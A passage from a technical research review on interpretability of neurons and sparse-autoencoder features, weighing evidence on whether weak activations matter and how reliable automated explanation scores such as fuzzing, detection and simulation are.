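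The weaker activations were often still related to the label. The bridge feature fired weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. The transit feature fired strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. The landmarks are good evidence that weak activations can mark weaker instances of a concept. The through-holes are less convincing, because someone who already knows the label can find a loose connection to almost anything. In the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators found patterns in the top sentences for random directions as often as in those for neurons. Mixing random texts into the ratings would show how often Claude gives a 1 or a 2 by chance.

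The four features are also unusually favourable cases, because Templeton and colleagues chose them for their straightforward interpretations. They note that these features don't represent the whole SAE, and that a label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows up mainly at low activations. If the bridge feature represents famous landmarks and responds most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, then its weak activations fit the feature and only the label is too narrow.

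Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little. They report that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without adding much to the SAE's reconstruction error. This supports the interference account for the weakest activations, but reconstruction error is a lenient test because it depends on squared values. If a feature's nonzero activations follow an exponential distribution and its direction is orthogonal to those of the other active features, the weaker half of its activations makes up 15% of the total activation but only 3% of the total of the squares. Removing that half would therefore add little to the error even if those activations were meaningful.

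### Features whose subject changes with strength

Two observations from 2026 show how far a feature's subject can shift as its activation changes. One concerns the nuclear weapons feature in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, which studies a model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. Examples in a lower band of the feature's activations, between 1.58 and 2.02, are about troops in Afghanistan and Iraq, an attack reported by Israeli media, a threat from Pakistan, and a prime minister's return to politics, which has no obvious connection to weapons.

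Most of these examples look like weaker instances of a concept such as military threats. They may also help the model classify articles, since it labeled all six articles shown from the top and all six from the lower band as world news. The same study shows this pattern more systematically for a sports statistics feature, with the model giving the sports category a high probability at every activation level. But an article about sports statistics contains many other signs that it is about sports, so this doesn't show that the feature's weak activations caused the classification.

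The Space Shuttle feature from the same study shows how easily a reader can mistake a weak activation for an unrelated one. The study cites the feature's weak activation on "uss enterprise" as a reference to the aircraft carrier rather than the shuttle *Enterprise*. But the excerpt shows only "like something from the uss enterprise", which could just as well mean the starship in *Star Trek*, in which case the activation is related to spacecraft. Another text in the same band is about *Star Trek* fans. Several people who tried the study's software asked to see whole articles because the short excerpts didn't give them enough context.

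The other observation is about images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an image generator to create pictures that activate a feature of the vision model DINOv3 to different degrees. Their method aims to draw images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(βs(x))

Here p(x) is how likely the image x is among natural images, s(x) is the feature's activation on it, and β controls how strongly the method favours high activations. For one feature, low-activation images showed green, court-like surfaces with line markings and usually no clear ball. At higher activations, a tennis ball became the one constant element and the surroundings varied more. An explainer that saw only the top images would probably write "tennis balls" and leave out the courts.

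This feature would also fit the idea that activation represents confidence, since a court makes a ball more likely without being a weaker kind of ball. However, the generator may add a court on the way to a tennis ball because the two usually appear together in photographs, even if the court does little to activate the feature. Photographs of empty courts would be a better test. Zhou and colleagues present this as an illustrative case, and the nuclear weapons feature is also a single example, so neither shows how common such shifts are.

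In some units, an intermediate activation level has its own exact meaning. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a unit that helps a small language model count brackets. It takes three distinct values, for positions outside any list, inside one list and inside a nested list. Its strongest activations alone would show only one of these states. The study tested how much such gradations matter by replacing each unit's activation with either a fixed low value or a fixed high value and measuring the model's loss. Some units, including the bracket counter, didn't seem to fit this two-level description but were still understandable.

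Other researchers leave out activation strength. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses SAE features to find patterns in large collections of data, records by default only whether a feature is active, on the grounds that the size of an activation is "not a well-understood or highly interpretable quantitative property". But a text that barely activates a feature then counts as much as one that activates it strongly, so an explanation that fits only the strong activations could mislead readers of the results.

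### Measuring the effect of weak activations

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested whether a network uses weak activations by removing them. They worked with ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, and set one neuron at a time to zero on each of 50,000 images. For each image x, they calculated the impact of neuron k:

Iₖ(x) = ½ (ΔAccₖ(x) − ΔLₖ(x))

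ΔAccₖ(x) is a score divided by the total number of correct answers. The score is 1 if the neuron makes the network's answer right, 0 if it makes no difference and −1 if it makes the answer wrong. ΔLₖ(x) is the loss with the neuron minus the loss without it, divided by the total loss. A positive impact therefore means that the neuron helps on that image.

They then ranked the images from the highest activation to the lowest and calculated how much of the neuron's total impact came from the top fraction β:

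TIₖ(β) = Σ |Iₖ(x)| over the top fraction β ÷ Σ |Iₖ(x)| over all images

If every image mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the impact. The table gives the measured averages. Its last column gives what the share from the top fraction β of images would be if a neuron's impact were proportional to its activation and its activations followed an exponential distribution, which is β(1 + ln(1/β)).

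| Top images | First layer | Last block of layers | All neurons | Expected if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 33.0% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% | 84.7% |

The method MILAN explains a neuron from its top 15 images, which account for about 0.3% of the neuron's impact. The usual form of CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100, which account for about 1.5%. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that explaining a neuron requires its whole activation range. La Rosa and colleagues reached the same conclusion after masking a unit's weakest activations changed almost 10% of a network's predictions.

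The strongest activations do matter more per image. Images in the top 10% each have about three times the average impact, while those in the weaker half each have a little under half the average. The weak activations add up because there are so many of them. The averages across all neurons are also close to what we would see if impact were proportional to activation. That may be partly a coincidence, since individual layers differ a great deal, but it suggests that the result can be explained without giving weak activations a special role.

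The experiment is good evidence that weak activations affect the network, but it doesn't show that they carry meaning. Top impact adds up absolute values, so it counts a harmful effect the same as a helpful one. Suppose weak activations are interference, and removing them improves the prediction on half of the images and worsens it by the same amount on the other half. Their absolute impact could be large even though they don't improve predictions overall. Adding up the signed impacts instead would help distinguish interference from useful information, because activations that carry useful information should help more often than they hurt. Oikarinen and Weng's method already calculates the signed values, so this would need no new measurements.

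The weaker half's share of the impact also depends on what value replaces the activation. If activations are exponentially distributed and the response is proportional to the change in activation, the weaker half accounts for 15% of the impact when activations are set to zero, but 47% when they are set to the neuron's average. The share rises because unusually low activations are well below the average, so replacing them also has a sizable effect.

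These percentages don't apply directly to SAE features. If a feature fires on one text in 1,000, the top 0.2% of texts include every text that activates it and therefore all of its direct effect. The relevant comparison for such a feature is between deciles of its nonzero activations. Oikarinen and Weng didn't make this comparison because they studied neurons.

### Describing a neuron as a weighted sum

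Oikarinen and Weng also propose a way of describing the whole range. A linear explanation lists several concepts, each with a weight, and predicts the neuron's activation by adding them up:

s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + … + constant

P(c|x) is the probability that concept c is present in image x. It comes from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits an image. To choose the concepts, Oikarinen and Weng fit weights for a large list of concepts to the neuron's activations on all the training images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They then build a short explanation one concept at a time. At each step, they test the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and add the best one. They stop at ten concepts, or earlier if no addition raises the correlation with the neuron's activation by at least 0.02.

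One neuron has the explanation

2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47

The predicted activation is 2.92 for a picture of a lobster, 1.77 for a trumpet and 0.47 for a picture with neither, so a single formula can assign different concepts to different levels of activation. These linear explanations are also shorter. They average between four and five concepts for ResNet-50's last block, while the separate formulas that La Rosa and colleagues wrote for five activation ranges had 15 concepts in total.

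Another neuron responds to snowmobiles, skis and sleds at high activations and to dogs at lower ones. Methods that use only the top images miss the dogs. The dogs seem to be a second concept, although sled dogs may link it to the first. Cammarata argues that many neurons gain related meanings in this way during training. A third neuron responds to different kinds of birds at different levels, which fits the weaker-instance account better.

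Oikarinen and Weng score explanations on 10,000 images that they didn't use to write them. A different version of SigLIP estimates whether each concept is present, and the correlation score compares the predicted activations with the real ones. For a second score, they put the predicted activation into the network in place of the real one, after adjusting its scale, and measure how far the loss moves from its normal value:

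score = 1 − (change in loss with the predicted activation) ÷ (change in loss with the neuron's average activation)

Both changes are absolute values summed over the images. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0. The table gives the mean scores for the last block of ResNet-50.

| Method | Correlation | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
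| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Linear explanation, human labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Linear explanation, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

The three older methods describe a neuron's highest activations, so the comparison supports using the whole range. But a linear explanation also has more concepts, and Oikarinen and Weng fit its weights to predict activations, which is what the correlation score measures. The number of concepts can't fully explain the advantage, because on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 the SigLIP explanations averaged fewer than two concepts and still scored 0.35, compared with 0.17 for CLIP-Dissect. The ResNet-50 score fell from 0.38 to 0.30 with a simulator from another model family, so using similar models to write and score the explanations helped somewhat, but the linear explanations still came first. Fitting linear explanations to the top images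 alone would show how much of the gain comes from including weaker activations.

Even the best-scoring explanations leave most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained. A correlation of 0.38 means that an explanation accounts for about 14% of the variation in activation, and a replacement score of 0.073 is far closer to the score for always predicting the average than to that for perfect prediction. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no short explanation. Their experiments show that activations across the whole range affect the network, but only a small part of that effect has a usable description.

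### Weak activations in SAE features and language models

Researchers often justify ignoring weak activations in SAE features by claiming that these activations have little effect. Templeton and colleagues write that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour, but give no measurement to support this. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* also calls low activations less important, citing Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues, so it adds no independent evidence.

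The claim is probably true of individual activations, since a larger one adds more of the feature's direction to the SAE's reconstruction, but it may be false of weak activations as a group. If the effect is proportional to the activation and activations are exponentially distributed, the strongest decile accounts for 33% of a feature's total effect. An explanation of only that decile would describe the most influential texts but miss the other 67% of the effect.

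Templeton and colleagues changed feature activations directly, but their experiments provide little evidence about weak activations. When they fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows the effect of the feature's direction at a strength that never occurred in the texts they examined.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to testing weaker activations. It studies a network that classifies aircraft, using the 50 images that most activated each selected feature. Setting a feature to zero only at the position where it was strongest had almost no effect on the network's output, while setting it to zero across the whole image had a larger effect. The weaker positions therefore had a larger combined effect than the strongest position had alone. But both effects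 were small, neither intervention changed any predictions, and all the images came from the top of the feature's range.

Tigges and colleagues found the best evidence for ignoring weak activations: in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's activations account for most of its influence. In ResNet-50, the top 10% of images accounted for less than a third of a neuron's impact. The two studies measure influence differently, but a gap this large suggests that the networks differ too. Explaining only the extremes would cover most of what a typical neuron does in the Qwen model, but much less of what one does in ResNet-50.

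Even in the Qwen model, the top 20 or 40 texts may not be enough. In a corpus of 10 million tokens, 3% is 300,000 tokens, and the top 40 examples may be no more typical of those tokens than of the neuron's activations as a whole.

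## Whether the scores are reliable enough to settle the dispute

On the standard test, explanations from stratified examples scored four points higher on fuzzing and two points higher on detection than explanations from top examples. Gaps that small could be due to which texts the researchers happened to sample. The gaps could also be repeatable but still reveal little about the explanations, if a scorer can find the right answers without using them.

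### Drawing the texts again

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures how much a feature's scores change when researchers repeat the procedure with different texts. The experiments used SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and Google's Gemini Flash wrote and scored the explanations. For each feature, the researchers took the 100 texts with the highest activations and made five random draws of ten texts each. Each draw produced a new explanation and new scores for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity.

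They measured the agreement between draws with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within))

Here σ²(between) is the variance between features, and σ²(within) is the variance of a single feature's scores across draws. An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score on every draw, and an ICC of 0 means a feature's score on one draw doesn't help predict its score on the next. Estimates can fall slightly below zero, and the paper treats anything under 0.5 as poor. The table gives the results for Pythia.

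| What the researchers changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The texts drawn | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| The corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| The explainer model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| The wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Redrawing the texts changed detection scores far more than switching to another company's explainer did. On Apertus, the ICCs for redrawing were even lower, between −0.08 and 0.16.

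The explanations often hardly changed. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to almost the same description of algebraic equations and variable assignments. Yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. The researchers conclude that the noise comes from the test texts rather than the explanations.

The scores probably look less stable than they would in a larger study, because the corpus had only 10,000 short texts. In a related experiment on the same corpus, 115 of 258 Pythia features fired in fewer than ten texts. For such a feature, a pool meant to hold the 100 top-activating texts must either hold far fewer or include texts on which the feature didn't fire.

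The average simulation score also moved from −0.12 on one draw to 0.52 on another. With 239 features, chance should move that average by only about 0.02. The draws' average scores ranked in the same order on Apertus, so something must have differed between draws for all features at once. For example, the random seed for each draw might have picked the same ranks for every feature. The ICC counts such a shift as instability within features. The published means and standard deviations suggest that removing it would raise the ICCs for simulation and purity on Pythia to roughly 0.1, which is still poor.

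The paper says this experiment is close to Paulo and colleagues' comparison of top and stratified examples, but its appendix contains no such comparison. Every draw came from the same pool of strong texts, so the experiment measures how much scores vary when the sampling method stays the same. A real difference between methods has to be larger than this variation.

### Why an average can be steady when single scores are not

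Unlike simulation and purity, the average detection and fuzzing scores were steady. On Pythia, average detection stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 over the five draws, and average fuzzing between 0.534 and 0.543.

The average score can be precise even when the ICC is low. In any one draw, detection scores varied between features with a standard deviation of about 0.055. An ICC of 0.18 means 82% of that variance is noise, so a single feature's score has a random error of about 0.05. Over 239 features, the errors mostly cancel, and the average has an error of about 0.05/√239, or 0.003.

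The errors don't cancel when picking out particular features. On average, fewer than one of the ten features with the highest detection scores on one draw was also in the top ten on another.

On Pythia, the averages from two draws typically differed by about 0.009 on detection and 0.005 on fuzzing. The four-point gap between sampling methods on fuzzing is far larger than that, but the two-point gap on detection is only about twice as large. On Apertus the averages varied less, so a two-point detection gap would stand out clearly. The comparison is rough, because the Pythia scores were closer to chance and each test had only ten activating texts. Still, like the standard errors of the medians, it supports the fuzzing gap more clearly than the detection gap.

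Choosing the better of two explanations for each feature is riskier, because it depends on single scores. The gaps for the "buffer" and food features were 15 to 35 points, large enough to trust on a test of 200 texts. If a feature's two explanations scored only two points apart, the choice between them would be close to random.

More texts would help. If errors are independent, averaging k draws raises the ICC to

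ICC(k) = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

By this formula, reaching an ICC of 0.75 would take 14 draws for Pythia's detection scores and six for its fuzzing scores. If all the noise came from the test texts, using the standard test's 100 activating texts per feature would raise an ICC of 0.18 to about 0.69.

### Right answers without the explanation

Repeating a test can't reveal a flaw that is present every time. Chen looked for such flaws by scoring simple rules that work without using the explanation. They rely only on how the test was built, such as how many tokens are marked in each text. The first two rows of the table give correlations, and the last two give balanced accuracies.

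| Test | What the rule uses | Rule | Language model scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's top-and-random sets, 400 neurons | Each excerpt's average activation | 0.288 | 0.160 |
| The same sets | Order of the excerpts in the file | 0.227 | 0.160 |
| Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs, 500 features | Number of marked tokens, given the number in non-activating texts | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs, 500 other features | Number of marked tokens alone | 0.902 | 0.844 |

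OpenAI's files list the five top-activating excerpts first, so the file-order rule predicts an activation of 1 on every token of those five and 0 on the rest. It beat GPT-4's simulator on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 was not given that order, and the 0.288 comes from the true activations, which no scorer has. The two figures show how much a predictor can gain by telling strong excerpts from the others, but they don't show that GPT-4 cheated.

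Chen separates this gain from success within excerpts with the formula

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r is the simulation score, r_w is the correlation within excerpts, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' real and predicted averages. η is the score for knowing every excerpt's true average, and η̂ is the equivalent for the predictions. Chen applied this formula to a commercial model called Jev, which scored 0.197 on the same neurons. Jev beat GPT-4 by 0.037, of which about 0.027 came from differences between excerpts and only 0.010 from differences within them. A gap between sampling methods on a top-and-random set could also come mainly from differences between excerpts.

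The fuzzing rule relies on a quirk in how Neuronpedia's software marks tokens. In activating texts, the software marks the tokens with at least 30% of the text's maximum activation, 1.9 tokens on average. In non-activating texts, it marks as many tokens as are active at all in the average activating text, which comes to 3.6. This second number is constant within a run, so anyone who knows it can recognise nearly every non-activating text by counting the marks. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them, but running the original software gave the same ones.

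The language models don't seem to have counted the marks. When Chen gave the non-activating texts marks that matched those in activating texts, the counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, but Llama 3.1 70B's score on the same texts changed by only 0.001.

Chen found a similar flaw in the current version of delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released. It marks every non-activating text at the same position, and a rule that checks only that position scores 0.978. But in the comparison of sampling methods, random explanations scored 0.51 on fuzzing. A scorer that relied on the marks would have done well with any explanation, so the scores there must depend mostly on the content of the explanations. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted particular texts, and the scores correlated moderately with these ratings (rank correlations of 0.69 for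 fuzzing and 0.59 for detection).

Scoring both explanations with the same test also limits how much a shared flaw can distort the comparison. If a scorer relied on the marks for a fifth of the texts and on the explanation for the rest, a true gap of five points would shrink to four, but the better explanation would still score higher.

Chen doesn't show that any published ranking is wrong. In a test on 49 features, Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's short excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on ordinary text, and Chen found no evidence that the flaws had changed the order. It is unknown how large a reordering the test could have detected.

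Paulo and colleagues reported that an SAE with 131,000 features scored three points higher on fuzzing than one with 16,000, but this gap did not reappear when Chen rescored about 190 features from each. The larger SAE scored 2.5 points lower, with a 95% interval from 5.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. Matching the marks hardly changed this. Comparing SAEs is harder than comparing sampling methods, because each SAE has its own features and some of the difference depends on which ones the researchers happen to pick. Still, a three-point gap between medians is evidently not enough to settle a question by itself.

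### Random networks as a baseline

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether high scores show that an SAE has found something a model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies of those models with random weights, and used Llama 3.1 70B to explain and score 100 features from each SAE. Fuzzing and detection scores were often similar for the trained and random models, especially the larger ones. Scores were near chance only for a control in which each token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

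The control suggests why random networks do so well. Even with random weights, a network usually receives the same vector for the same word, so an SAE can find features that fire on a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers". Those features are easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured how specific a feature is to particular words with the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of zero. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which fits the idea that those layers contain more abstract features. In random models it stayed low.

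Strong and weak examples of a single-word feature contain the same word, so sampling from the top or from the whole distribution should lead to much the same explanation. A large share of such features would therefore pull the average gap in scores toward zero. If 60% of features showed no gap and the other 40% showed a gap of five points, the average would be two points. Reporting the gap separately for low-entropy and high-entropy features would reveal this. However, Heap and colleagues computed entropy from top-activating examples, which would make a feature look simpler than it is if it fires most strongly on one word and more weakly on many others. The entropy calculation for this comparison should use examples from every activation decile.

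*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead, either freezing parts of it at random values or letting its directions move only a limited distance from a random start. In a single run, these SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The restricted SAEs still learned a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that start, far more than two random directions would have. But a severe restriction on what an SAE can learn lowered the score about as much as switching from stratified to top examples, so the size of a gap is a poor guide to its importance.

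### What a fair comparison has to report

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes a minimum checklist for any paper that reports such scores: the corpus, the number of activating texts and how the researchers selected them, the number of draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. Chen adds that researchers should publish the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation. A comparison of sampling methods needs these and several things more:

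- The pool behind each sample, including how many features had too few activating texts for the methods to choose differently.
- Several draws of the explainer's texts and, separately, of the test texts, with the ICC for each. Varying both together can't show whether a change in score comes from the explanation or the test.
- The difference between methods for each feature, with a confidence interval for the average. If the two scores for a feature have a correlation of 0.7, this cuts the standard error over 500 features from about 0.010 to 0.005, enough to resolve a gap of two points. The spread of the differences would also show how many features resemble "buffer" and how many resemble food.
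- Sensitivity in each decile, and specificity on both random texts and near-misses.
- Results on a test from the top decile as well as on one from all ten, since the choice of test can decide the winner.
- The score of shuffled explanations on the same texts, and for fuzzing, marks that follow the same pattern in activating and non-activating texts.
- For simulation, the part of the score that comes from within texts.
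- Separate results for features that fire on one word and features that fire on many.

At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for detection, scoring two explanations for each of 500 features on five draws of 200 texts each would cost about $60 in total.
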